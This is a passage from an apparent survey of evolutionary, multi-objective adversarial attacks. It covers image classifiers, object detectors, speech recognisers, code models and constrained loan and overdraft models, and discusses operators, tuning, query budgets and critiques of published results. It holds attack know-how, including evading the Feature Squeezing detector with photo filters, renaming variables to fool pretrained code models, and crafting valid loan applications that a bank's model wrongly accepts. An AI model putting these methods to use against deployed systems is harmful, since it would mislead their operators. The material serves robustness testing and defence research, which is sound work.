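where *x* is the current candidate, *best* is the best candidate in the population, *a*, *b* and *c* are random candidates, and *F* sets the step size. Suppose that for one colour value *x* is 4, *best* is 14, *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *c* is 2. With *F* at 0.5, the new value is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17.

Crossover then creates a child by taking each number from *v* with probability CR, the crossover rate, and otherwise from *x*. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a CR of 0.9 replaces about 2,765 of them and a CR of 0.1 about 307. The mutation steps shrink as the candidates become more alike, which helps the search refine a good solution. If all the candidates become identical, the steps become zero and the search stops.

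Simulated binary crossover places two children symmetrically around the midpoint of their parents. For parents *p* and *q*, the children are

(*p* + *q*)/2 ± β × (*q* − *p*)/2.

A value of β above 1 puts the children outside the parents, and a value below 1 puts them between the parents. The operator draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and sets

β = (2*u*)^(1/(η + 1)) if *u* ≤ 0.5, and β = (1/(2(1 − *u*)))^(1/(η + 1)) otherwise.

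A higher crossover index η keeps children closer to their parents, so the search makes smaller adjustments and explores less widely. With parents at 2 and 4 and *u* at 0.9, an index of 1 gives children at about 0.76 and 5.24, while an index of 15 gives 1.89 and 4.11.

Polynomial mutation changes a single candidate by adding a random step to some of its numbers. It has its own index, η, and a higher index also makes the steps smaller. In the basic form, the step is the allowed range times 1 − (2(1 − *u*))^(1/(η + 1)) for *u* above 0.5, with matching negative steps for lower *u*. Half of all steps are larger than 29% of the range with an index of 1, 11% with an index of 5, and 4% with an index of 15.

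*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) describes an attack for data whose values must obey fixed rules. It uses polynomial mutation and two-point crossover, which cuts both parents at the same two places and swaps the middle sections. The search starts from identical copies of the original input because the original already obeys the rules, and this worked better than random starting points in preliminary tests. Swapping sections between identical parents changes nothing, so mutation must supply all the variety at first.

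### Crossover with two candidates

SA-MOO, which ranks successful attacks above failed ones, keeps only two candidates, each with up to 24 changed pixels on small images. Crossover replaces some of one candidate's changed pixels with changed pixels from the other. Mutation replaces some changed pixels with random new ones. The settings *p*c and *p*m limit the share of the 24 pixels that crossover and mutation, respectively, may replace.

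Williams and Li tried five values, from 0.1 to 0.5, for each of two settings, which makes 25 combinations. They tested each combination by attacking a model hardened against adversarial examples, using 100 CIFAR-10 images. They ran all the tests twice, once with constant mutation strength and once with mutation that weakened as the attack used up its queries.

The mutation setting had a large effect on success, while the crossover setting hardly mattered. With constant mutation, success rates ranged from roughly 15% to 40% for targeted attacks and from 50% to 75% for untargeted ones. With weakening mutation, they ranged from about 40% to 45% and from 77% to 82%. The best combinations did similarly well under both schemes, so weakening the mutation mainly reduces the harm from a poor starting value. Chance may explain some of the remaining differences under that scheme, since five percentage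 points of untargeted success is five images out of 100.

Williams and Li also removed crossover altogether. On two hardened models, the success rates stayed exactly the same for both kinds of attack, and the average number of changed pixels differed by at most 0.02. This agreement is suspiciously close, because removing an operator changes the random choices that follow, and some of the thousands of attacks should have ended differently even if crossover were useless. Crossover may have had no effect in the code, or the table may repeat some results.

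Even so, crossover is likely to have little effect here. Williams and Li point out that such a small population has little variety and soon converges, after which the search relies on mutation alone. Suppose one of the two candidates is a child of the other, and mutation has replaced 5 of its 24 pixels. The two still share 19. Crossover can only bring in pixels that a candidate lacks, so it can exchange at most five, whether *p*c allows 5 pixels or 12. The search has already tried all five in a very similar image.

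A population of two candidates has only one possible pair of parents for crossover. A population of 20 has 190 pairs and one of 500 has 124,750, although many of the pairs in these larger populations may be close relatives.

Williams and Li's experiment is reasonable evidence that a two-candidate attack can do without crossover. This is consistent with Doerr and Qu's proof that crossover can speed up a single-objective genetic algorithm even with two candidates, because for a population of two, their formula guarantees a gain only when the search has to cross a gap of roughly 1,800 bits. The experiment provides little evidence about attacks with larger and more varied populations.

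### A grid of 64 settings

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tuned NSGA-II much more thoroughly in *TESTNAV*, which searches for harmful combinations of ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise. Each candidate consists of four severity levels from 0 to 5, so there are only 1,296 possible candidates. They tested populations of 20, 50, 80 and 110, and values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for both the crossover index and the mutation index, for a total of 64 settings. With four benchmarks, two quality measures per benchmark and ten repetitions, this took 5,120 runs.

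Settings were ranked by the number of cases in which they found at least 99.9% of the Pareto front, with ties broken by the better worst-case result. The top-ranked setting had a population of 110, a crossover index of 1 and a mutation index of 5. This was the largest population and the lowest crossover index tested, so the best values may lie outside the tested range.

The low indices probably owe much to the coarse severity levels. The operators produce fractions, which the search rounds to the nearest whole level, and rounding cancels any step smaller than half a level. For the basic form of polynomial mutation, away from the ends of the scale, the chance that a mutated value actually changes is easy to work out:

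| Mutation index | Chance that the level changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 15 | 19% |

Rounding hinders crossover even more. When the parents are at levels 1 and 3, crossover with an index of 1 produces a level different from both parents' about 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for an index of 15. Rounding cancels far fewer steps in an image attack that can set each colour to any of 256 values, so these indices are a poor guide for that kind of attack.

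The set-up also explains the large population. The fronts had between 12 and 30 points, so a population of 110 is about four to nine times as large. This resembles the rule for OneMinMax, but the reason must be different. Arif and colleagues counted a front point as found if the search had ever evaluated it, even if NSGA-II later dropped it from the population. They also allowed 6,480 proposals, five times the number of possible candidates, and repeated proposals needed no new evaluation. Under these conditions, the best-scoring setting is the one that eventually finds nearly every front point, which may not be the one that finds a good attack soonest.

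The settings were tuned on the same four benchmarks used to report results, so the search may do less well on new ones. The single-score genetic algorithm in the comparison used the same settings, although they were chosen for the Pareto search.

### Breadth and depth at a fixed query budget

Published attacks differ greatly in how many candidates they keep and how many queries they use. The table gives approximate upper limits for a single attack on one image. The 20-candidate row comes from the Delft comparison of five algorithms on ImageNet photographs.

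| Search | Population | Generations | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Li, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Williams and Li, ImageNet | 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Delft comparison | 20 | 600 | 12,000 |
| Suzuki and colleagues | 500 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Zarzecki and Arabas | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |

The search by Suzuki and colleagues re-evaluates only about a fifth of its population in each generation, so it needs about 100,000 queries instead of 500,000. TESTNAV does not fit in the table because each of its evaluations covers a whole test set. The test set in its image benchmark has 10,000 images, so testing all 1,296 combinations would take about 13 million model predictions.

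If a search evaluates *N* new candidates per generation, a budget of *Q* queries pays for about *Q*/*N* generations. A larger population gives more breadth, but each line of descent then has fewer generations in which to improve. A simple model shows how steep this trade can be. Suppose every generation breeds *N* children from the best candidate so far, and each child has a probability *p* of being an improvement. The chance that a generation brings an improvement is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the average cost of each step forward is

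*N* / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*) queries.

With one child in 50 an improvement, a budget of 1,000 queries gives these results:

| Population | Generations | Expected steps forward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 17 |
| 110 | 9 | 8 |
| 500 | 2 | 2 |

Going from 2 candidates to 20 wastes few queries, because two improvements rarely turn up in the same generation. With 110 or 500, several children often improve on the same parent, but the search can build on only one of them. SA-MOO's tiny population therefore makes sense for 1,000 queries, and a population of 500 would be far too large. This analysis leaves out the time that large populations can save. If the model under attack can process many inputs at once, a large generation takes hardly longer than a small one.

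The model also leaves out dead ends, which are the main reason to keep several lines of descent. Suppose half of all starting points can't lead to a successful attack. A single line then fails at least half the time, however many queries it gets. Four separate lines all start from dead ends only about 6% of the time, but each gets 250 queries, enough for about five steps forward. Four lines are therefore better if a successful attack takes three steps. If it takes fifteen, all four will probably run out of queries, while a single line still has a fair chance.

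A Pareto search has to divide its queries among many trade-offs. With 1,000 queries and 20 trade-offs, each gets 50, enough for about one improvement. An improvement to one trade-off can also help its neighbours, and crossover can pass on useful changes, but finding a full front still takes many more queries than a single attack.

Better crossover may reduce the need for a large population. *MoCo-EA* (2026) describes an evolutionary attack whose crossover uses paths between adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with populations of 15, 30 and 45, and took almost the same number of generations with each, so the larger populations mainly added queries. Larger populations might still be more reliable against a model that is harder to attack, but this test could not have shown that because even the smallest population always succeeded.

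The best population size can also change during a search, because improvements usually become rarer as the attack gets better. If one child in 50 is an improvement, a population of 110 needs well over twice as many queries per step forward as a population of 2. If only one in 500 is an improvement, the larger population needs about 556 queries and the smaller about 500, a difference of only 11%. This favours starting with a small population and enlarging it later.

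*Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) proposes a version of NSGA-II that starts with four candidates and doubles the population after a set number of evaluations, up to a maximum. The paper proves runtime bounds that do not depend on the maximum, provided it is at least slightly larger than the Pareto front, so overestimating the size of the front does much less harm than in standard NSGA-II. With 1,000 queries and a doubling every 200, an attack would run for about 97 generations and finish with 64 candidates, compared with 15 generations for a population fixed at 64.

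## What the searches found on images, object detectors and speech

Published multi-objective attacks mostly use the same few algorithms. They differ more in what a candidate may change, from single pixels to photo filters to the sounds of a synthetic voice. Most experiments were run from 2018 to 2022 on models that are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. The set-ups are still worth studying because they often explain the results better than the choice of algorithm does.

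### One frog and six larger photographs

Suzuki and colleagues began with one CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, which a small network recognised with 99.28% confidence. The search could change all 3,072 colour values. It required attacks to succeed and minimised both the number of changed pixels and the total change. The attacks on the final front changed from 15 to over 400 pixels. They filled a gap between earlier evolutionary attacks, which made large changes to a few pixels, and gradient attacks, which made tiny changes to all of them.

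The width of this range probably owes much to how the search started. Suzuki and colleagues divided the first population into eight groups with different limits:

| Most pixels changed | Largest change, in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 35% | 50 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 65% | 25 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 16 |

From the 20% group onwards, the two limits roughly offset each other, so the groups start with similar amounts of total change, spread over more and more pixels. Changing 20% of the pixels by 100 levels averages 20 levels over the whole image, and changing 95% of them by 16 levels averages about 15.

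Without the groups, a random start would change nearly every pixel. To reach a sparse attack, the search would then have to return hundreds of values to exactly zero, which operators that add random steps rarely do. Suzuki and colleagues report no run without the groups, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The groups may also have determined the sparse end of the front. The 0.5% limit comes to 15 of the 3,072 colour values, the same number as in the sparsest attack found. If the paper counts colour values as pixels, the search found nothing sparser than the attacks it started with.

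For five larger photographs, adding the unaltered image to the starting population reportedly made the trade-off clearer. The unaltered image supplies one end of the front and also helps produce new candidates. When differential evolution takes the difference from a strong perturbation to none and adds part of it to a similar strong perturbation, the result is a weaker version of the same attack.

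The rotation-resistant attack on the frog used three objectives and ran for 2,000 generations. Its perturbation lowers the frog probability at every angle tested, but the wrong label varies with the angle. The model predicts cat at four of the nine angles, truck at three, and bird and deer at one each. This fits the objectives, which reward a low frog probability regardless of which label replaces it. If the search tested each candidate at all nine angles, it needed about 1.8 million model predictions for one small picture.

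A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, too many to evolve one by one. Suzuki and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns, from smooth to finely striped. The search evolved up to ten alterations to these patterns and chose one, or none, for each block. With ten alterations, each candidate had only 1,424 numbers. On a photograph of a cat, ten alterations gave a less conspicuous attack than one, probably because repeating a single alteration across the picture makes it easier to see.

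Among the five further photographs, the standard classifier VGG16 classified an airliner as an aircraft carrier with 94.9% confidence and an electric guitar as an eft, a kind of newt, with 19.7%. It also labelled a promontory "alp", which counted as a successful attack, although "cliff" and "valley" would have counted as correct. With the frog and the cat, this makes seven photographs, which are enough to show that one search can produce very different attacks but too few to show how often it succeeds.

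### Restricting where the changes go

Wang and colleagues made the search easier on large photographs by restricting it to the region that matters most to a classifier. The target model's internals are hidden, so they found this region using a substitute, a small public network called SqueezeNet. A class activation map shows which parts of the picture contributed to SqueezeNet's answer, and the search may change only pixels where the map is above zero.

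In PICA, Wang and colleagues also left out every second pixel in a chequerboard pattern, because neighbouring pixels usually carry similar information. If the region covers a third of the photograph, these two steps reduce the search from 150,528 numbers to about 25,000.

Reducing the photograph helps because the search evaluates only 10,000 candidates, and PICA's mutation changes one number per child on average. Mutation can therefore reach at most 7% of the numbers in the full photograph, but up to 40% of those in the reduced one. Crossover changes many more values, but only by recombining or stretching the parents' values.

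On 100 ImageNet photographs, Wang and colleagues compared PICA with their own run of the earlier method. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Model | Unaltered | Suzuki and colleagues | PICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 85% | 7% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 83% | 18% | 2% |

The earlier method already fooled the models most of the time, so PICA's larger improvement is in how the images look. In the examples shown, the earlier method's noise covers the whole picture and is easy to see, while PICA's is much fainter. There is less evidence that each of PICA's two steps helps, because Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each step on only one photograph.

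The attention-guided attack without the chequerboard uses a more specialised algorithm. Each candidate has a list of switches that determine whether each value changes, and a list of strengths. During the search, two small neural networks learn compressed versions of these lists from the undominated candidates, and some of the breeding uses the compressed versions. The first population starts at a fifth of normal strength. With 50 candidates and 200 generations, this attack reduced accuracy on 2,000 photographs from 77.1% to zero for ResNet-101 and from 78.4% to zero for Inception-v3.

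Wang and colleagues compare this with ZOO, the gradient-estimating attack, which left ResNet-101 with 10% accuracy after about 264,000 queries. The new attack needs far fewer queries, but they are wrong to say that it also makes smaller changes than its five rivals. On ResNet-101, its changes had an average *l*₂ size of 3.96, smaller than those of ZOO and one other attack but larger than those of the remaining three. One of those three, Boundary Attack, averaged only 0.036. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, so its reported failures must depend on some limit on the size of the change. This makes the success rates hard to compare.

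Concentrating changes on the main object can make them easier to notice, because people look there too. Sen and colleagues found that changes around a cat's eyes were more noticeable than scattered ones. Since *l*₂ does not measure where changes fall, it may overstate the quality of results from a search restricted to the main object, unless the restriction reduces the change by enough to compensate.

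### Photo filters and a detector

Baia and colleagues searched for a single sequence of photo filters that would fool a model on most images. They used five filters modelled on Instagram's, each with two adjustable settings. An outer search chose the order of the filters, an inner search adjusted the settings, and NSGA-II selected for high attack success and a low rate of detection.

The detector, Feature Squeezing, compares the model's output for an image with its output for simplified copies with fewer colours or less fine detail. A large difference suggests an attack, because many perturbations depend on details that simplification removes. A filter changes the whole picture smoothly, so simplification is likely to remove less of its effect.

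Baia and colleagues ran the search on 200 CIFAR-10 images and then applied the resulting filters to 9,800 others. The best version fooled the model on 63.8% of them, and the detector caught 3.4% of those successes. They acknowledge that other attacks reach success rates above 90%. However, the detector's published detection rate for eleven other attacks on CIFAR-10 was 84.5%. At that rate, an attack with 90% success would get only about 14% of images past both the model and the detector, compared with about 62% for the filters.

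This comparison favours the filters, because the search optimised against this detector and the eleven other attacks did not. A defender with a different detector might catch far more. The search also had only 120 possible filter orders, since it used five filters without repeats, plus ten settings to adjust, so a defender could train a model on many of the same combinations.

Attacks may be able to avoid detection without such a low success rate. A follow-up from October 2021 by Baia, Milani and Poggioni, *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*, raised test success to 71.9% with five filters and 79.5% with seven, while the detector caught under 2.5% of the successful attacks. Both rates improved on those of the first study, which had therefore probably not reached the Pareto front.

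The follow-up added image quality as a third objective. Scores from three standard quality measures that work without the original image did not match the damage done by filters. Baia and colleagues instead trained a network to reproduce ordinary photographs and used its error as the quality score, assuming it would reproduce heavily altered pictures badly. Some of the resulting images looked dull and "sandblasted", but their scores did not reflect this, probably because washed-out pictures have little detail and are easy to reproduce.

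### Disturbing an object detector from a distance

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Doan and colleagues tested whether noise in one part of a street scene could disturb detection in another. They changed only the right half of the picture and examined the detections in the left half.

The damage score compares the boxes before and after the attack. For each original box, it takes the new box with the same label that overlaps it best and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The average is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if every object disappears or changes its label. The search minimised this average and the *l*₂ size of the noise, and maximised the distance between the noise and the objects.

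The experiments used 25 trained copies of each of two detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR, and attacked each copy on 16 images from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. Each search ran 101 candidates for 100 generations, or roughly 10,000 queries. DETR was easier to disturb. In one scene, faint noise on the right shrank its box around a car on the left, while plainly visible noise had no noticeable effect on YOLOv5. A plausible explanation is that DETR is a transformer, whose attention mechanism directly connects distant parts of a picture. But distant noise could affect YOLOv5 too, and it missed bicycles on the right of one picture when the noise was only on the left.

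The attacks also produced "ghost" objects where nothing was there. The search did not reward these errors, because the damage score is based only on the original boxes. The score also counts every original box as correct, so removing a false detection registers as damage even though it improves the result. The score covers the whole picture, so changes to objects in the noisy half can lower it. The best evidence that noise affects distant objects therefore comes from individual pictures rather than the average score.

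Doan and colleagues plot only three attacks per search, the best one on each objective. The one with the smallest perturbation is presumably the unaltered image, which they put in the starting population. Their comparison of the two detectors omits the trade-offs in between, which are the main reason to use NSGA-II.

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, applied the same algorithm to object detection for robots that the Danish Technological Institute is developing to take old laptops apart. A detector that misplaces a screw can make the robot damage the laptop. Each candidate is one soft-edged patch of colour near an annotated object, described by seven numbers: two for position, one for radius, one for softness and three for colour. The objectives are the detector's confidence, the accuracy of its boxes, and the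 patch's area multiplied by its strength.

NSGA-II produced failure rates of 10.4% to 26.3% on three detectors, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% for random search, and used weaker patches. This is good evidence that selection helps even with only seven numbers to search. Two detectors mostly gave the wrong label, while the third mostly put boxes in the wrong place, a difference that a single failure rate would not show. The size objective is less informative because a patch covering 1% of the picture at full strength scores the same as one covering 4% at a quarter of the strength, though a person may notice one much sooner.

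### Sound recordings and their transcripts

Khare and colleagues attacked two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech and Kaldi, using 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice dataset. A two-second recording contains 32,000 amplitude values. Their quality objective compares the MFCCs of the original and altered recordings. MFCCs are a standard summary of how sound energy is spread over the frequencies people hear. The attack objective is the edit distance between the transcripts before and after the attack, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

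The search started with 100 noisy copies of each recording, kept the best 30 candidates per generation and stopped after at most 50 generations. Khare and colleagues tried both NSGA-II and a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm. They call their measure of success the word error rate, which is usually a percentage, but their values appear to be numbers of wrong words per recording:

| Recogniser | Original | Simpler algorithm | NSGA-II | Attacks made for the other recogniser |
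|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Kaldi | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.68 | 1.9 |

The paper's headline increase of 980% is a rise from 0.5 to 5.4 wrong words. In one example, "the one you are blocking" became "the money of locking". Neither algorithm was better on both recognisers. Attacks made for one recogniser also caused errors in the second, but fewer than attacks made for that second recogniser.

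The search ends with several undominated recordings, and Khare and colleagues pick one at random. This wastes much of the benefit of a Pareto search, because the pick can be a faint alteration that causes few errors even when the search has found a much stronger attack. Choosing the recording closest to the original that causes, say, at least three word errors would make better use of the same queries.

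Twenty-seven listeners could not tell altered recordings from originals better than chance, and more than 80% needed little or no effort to understand the altered ones. When asked whether a recording had been manipulated, 27% said they heard ticks in the background. The listeners' transcripts of the altered recordings had 1.5 wrong words on average. Khare and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks hardly affect people, but they don't give the average for the original recordings, so it is unclear how many of the errors the noise caused.

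An attacker who plays noise over somebody else's speech can't time it exactly. In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) searched for noise that works at any moment. Their target was a classifier for ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "right", so they measured its confidence in the correct word instead of errors in a transcript. They adapted the objectives used for the rotating frog, minimising the mean and standard deviation of this confidence over nine time shifts of up to half a second, along with the MFCC distance.

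Both the command and the noise last one second. If the noise plays on a loop, starting 0.7 seconds late is the same as starting 0.3 seconds early, so noise that works for every shift of up to half a second works whenever it starts. Ishida and Ono found such noise for six of the ten commands. The earlier attack they compared it with lost its effect after even a small shift.

They also tested whether the standard deviation was worth including. For the command "down", they compared two attacks with the same mean confidence. The one with the higher standard deviation failed at some shifts between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, while the other worked throughout. The example is clear but covers only one recording. An attack counted as successful if confidence in the correct word fell below 0.49, which does not guarantee a wrong label. They added the noise digitally, so the results leave out the effects of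 loudspeakers, echo and distance.

### Searching inside a generator

Noise added to a recording can always become audible. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, instead alter the instructions to a speech synthesiser. Their method, GATAS, works in the synthesiser's latent space, the internal numbers from which it produces sound. Each phoneme, or basic speech sound, has 512 such numbers. GATAS gives each phoneme one weight κ between 0 and 1 and computes

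*h*′ = (1 − κ) × *h* + κ × *r*,

where *h* holds the phoneme's normal numbers and *r* holds random numbers with similar statistics. A sentence with 30 phonemes then needs 30 weights instead of 15,360 numbers.

The search minimises the share of content words that survive in the transcript and maximises a standard measure of speech quality. If "turn on the light" becomes "turn on the night", one of two content words survives. The target was Whisper, a modern speech recogniser. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also ran the same search on the sound wave itself. The success rates were 98% for GATAS and 99% for the sound-wave search, which succeeded only by ruining the recording. Listeners rated the technical quality of GATAS's speech at 4.81, compared with 4.92 for unaltered speech and at most 3.73 for any other method in the study.

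The results of Wilbrand Peña and colleagues support the claim that attack success and quality conflict much less in the latent space, but not their conclusion that the conflict disappears. Listeners' ratings for semantic quality still fell from 4.01 to 3.86, and one rival method scored 3.98. GATAS produces new synthetic speech, so it suits testers better than attackers who need to alter an existing recording of a particular person.

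GATAS can compare its output with an unaltered reading of the same sentence, but Nesmachnow and Toutouh, in a paper that appeared in July 2025, do not start from an original. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers and a requested class into a new picture. Each candidate is one such list, with 100 numbers for a handwritten digit and 80 for a CIFAR-10 object. They search for lists whose pictures the classifier gets wrong.

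The more effective of the two fitness scores they tested adds

1 − (highest probability − second-highest probability) and 1 − (probability of the requested class).

Suppose the search asks the generator for a 3:

| Classifier's probabilities | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 0.99 for "3", 0.01 for "9" | 0.03 |
| 0.01 for "3", 0.99 for "9" | 1.01 |
| 0.49 for "3", 0.51 for "9" | 1.49 |
| 0.50 for "9", 0.50 for "5" | 2.00 |

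The score ranks a narrow mistake above a confident one, so it rewards doubt as well as error. The reported success rates, 35% for digits and 75% for objects, are the share of all pictures generated during the searches that the classifier got wrong, not the usual share of attacked inputs. A single productive run can therefore add thousands of similar pictures to the total. The results also varied greatly by digit, with 108,399 misclassified pictures for 3 and 1,698 for 9.

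RMSE, SSIM and LPIPS cannot be used without an original to compare against. Quality then means that a picture looks real and that people would give it the requested label. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the pictures met both standards, but they report no measurement or survey to support this. The label is the more serious concern, because an easy way to make a classifier uncertain between 3 and 9 is to draw a shape that really is halfway between them. Mutation can also push the generator's input numbers outside the range it was trained on, and its pictures may then no longer match the requested label.

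People could check this by labelling a random sample of the misclassified pictures without knowing which class the search had requested. If they chose the requested digit for 80% of the sample, the success rate for digits would fall from 35% to 28%.

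## Text and code, where the altered input must still work

Slightly altering one pixel of a photograph barely changes it, but changing one character of a program can stop it from running, and changing one word of a film review can turn praise into criticism. The most important measure of quality for inputs like these is whether they still work. A sentence must keep its meaning, a program must run and give the same results, and the figures in a loan application must add up.

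Visual quality declines gradually, but many functional requirements are either met or not. A program that doesn't run is useless, however well it fools a model. The search can either enforce these requirements as constraints on every accepted candidate or repair candidates after each change. Only the remaining aspects of quality, such as how natural a variable name looks, trade off smoothly against attack success.

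### Renaming one variable

This short Python function computes an average price:

```
def average(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total / len(prices)
```

The name `total` occurs four times. An attack on a model that reads code might rename it in several ways:

| Change | Runs | Right answer | How it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` becomes `amount` everywhere | yes | yes | natural |
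| `total` becomes `qz7` everywhere | yes | yes | odd |
| `total` becomes `count` everywhere | yes | yes | misleading |
| `total` becomes `amount` except in the last line | no | no | natural |
| `total` becomes `price` everywhere | yes | no | natural |

The last version runs without an error, but the loop already uses the name `price`, so each pass overwrites the running sum. For prices of 1, 2 and 6, it returns 4 instead of 3. A search should reject the last two versions outright and rank the first three by how natural they look.

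Renaming identifiers is a popular attack because, as *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) points out, one new name changes the code in several places and the program still compiles. Simple rules prevent most renamings that would break the program. ALERT, the attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), renames only local variables, which code outside the function does not use. The attack in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) accepts a new name only if it doesn't already occur in the program.

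An altered program can still work but mislead its readers. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) tested which names matter most to models that summarise code. Attacks succeeded 88.81% of the time when they changed names in method declarations, but only 27.12% when they changed names in statements that raise errors. A method's name often summarises what the method does, so a misleading one could fool a programmer too.

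### Loan applications that must add up

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* attacks models that accept or reject loans. The monthly instalment *I* in each application depends on the loan amount *L*, the interest rate per month *R* and the number of months *T*:

*I* = *L* × *R*(1 + *R*)^*T* / ((1 + *R*)^*T* − 1).

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If a search lowers the loan to 9,000 but doesn't change the instalment, the application is inconsistent, because the instalment should now be 298.93.

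The search could discard this candidate, but it will make little progress if nearly every change breaks a rule. It could repair the candidate by recalculating the instalment, which works whenever a formula supplies the missing value. It could also keep the candidate and add a penalty equal to the size of the error, here 33.21. For a rule that *a* must not exceed *b*, the penalty is max(0, *a* − *b*), and the search adds up the penalties for all the rules.

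MoEvA2, the paper's evolutionary attack, minimises this total penalty as a third objective, alongside the model's score for the correct class and the distance from the original. A candidate with a small violation is still useless to an attacker, but reducing the penalty moves the search closer to a valid application. At the end, only candidates with a penalty of zero count. With Pareto ranking, however, invalid candidates can take up places in the population merely because they fool the model with small changes.

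The table gives the share of 4,000 loan applications for which the attack on a neural network met each condition.

| Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Gradient attack, then a solver to fix the figures | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient attack with penalties | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

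Correcting the figures only at the end undid the attack. MoEvA2 did far better, but it was less effective against random forests, which combine many decision trees. Its success rates against four random forests ranged from 5.41% to 41.51%.

When an altered application obeys the formula, the model's new answer may still be correct. Someone who could not repay 10,000 may be able to repay 9,000, in which case accepting the smaller loan would be correct. The success rates count every valid application that changes the model's answer, so they may overstate how often the model is wrong.

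Gradient attacks have improved since. The one in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) repairs the input after every step and alters only the values that the attacker can change. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) runs a gradient attack first and uses the slower evolutionary search only on the inputs where that attack fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (June 2025) still described the evolutionary method as the state of the art among search-based attacks on this kind of data.

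### A bank's overdraft system

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues worked with a bank to test the random forest that approves or rejects its customers' overdrafts. Each overdraft request has 46 values, and an attacker could change 16 of them. An existing attack fooled the model in 74.86% of cases, but none of the altered requests obeyed the bank's rules.

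Their own search has four objectives: fool the model, stay close to the original request, obtain a large overdraft and obey the rules. It turned 8.45% of 4,000 correctly rejected requests into valid ones that the model accepted for a worthwhile sum. The table shows the results of removing an objective.

| Objectives | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both, with a worthwhile sum |
|---|---|---|---|
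| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 8.45% |
| Without closeness | 0% | 31.18% | 0% |
| Without overdraft size | 100% | 18.79% | 0% |

Staying close to the original request turned out to be essential for validity, because the original obeys all the rules and a candidate that moves far from it is likely to break at least one. In image attacks, closeness mainly keeps the change hard to see.

Ghamizi and colleagues' search, which they call multi-objective, combines the objectives in a weighted sum, with by far the largest weight on obeying the rules. They also tried NSGA-II but report only a limited improvement, so the study provides little evidence for Pareto ranking. The search required a lot of computation, generating about 200,000 new candidates per request.

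After the team retrained the model on successful attacks, the same search found no successful attacks in 4,000 new requests. This is encouraging, but they don't report the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary requests, and a model that rejects more requests of every kind would also resist the attack. Retraining against MoEvA2 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.8% on a network that detects malicious internet traffic, but only from 97.48% to 85.20% on the loan network.

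### Crossover between valid inputs

Crossover can produce an invalid child from two valid parents. Suppose one loan application asks for 10,000 over 36 months, with an instalment of 332.14, and another asks for 10,000 over 24 months, with an instalment of 470.73. A child that takes the term from the second and the instalment from the first breaks the formula relating the instalment to the amount and term. MoEvA2's two-point crossover copies values unchanged, so each value stays within its own allowed range. Related values next to each other in the list usually stay together, but a cut can still separate them.

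Splicing the text of two programs can leave brackets unclosed and variables undefined, so attacks on code often apply crossover to a list of changes instead of to the program itself. In ALERT, each candidate is a list of old names paired with new ones, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*. Crossover can then exchange whole renamings, and the attack applies each one throughout the program.

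Even this needs a check. In the averaging function, one parent might rename `total` to `amount` and another might rename `price` to `amount`. Each parent works, but a child that inherits both renamings uses one name for two variables and returns the wrong average.

### HydraText

*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents HydraText, an attack that replaces words with similar ones from a dictionary. In each round, it picks a candidate at random and makes three children from it without crossover. One child replaces one more word, one restores an original word, and one exchanges one replacement for another.

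HydraText has three objectives: fool the model, replace as few words as possible, and keep the meaning close to the original. A neural network estimates how close the meanings are by converting both texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. This third objective is used only to choose between candidates that are equal on the other two.

When the model returns scores, HydraText's first objective is 1 for any successful attack and 1 minus the probability of the correct class for a failed one. All successful attacks therefore tie on this objective, as they do when negative margins are replaced with zero, and the final set keeps only the smallest one, if the search finds any. The failed candidates in the set all have fewer replacements than that attack and serve as starting points for a smaller one. HydraText uses Pareto ranking to find one good attack and doesn't offer a choice of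 trade-offs.

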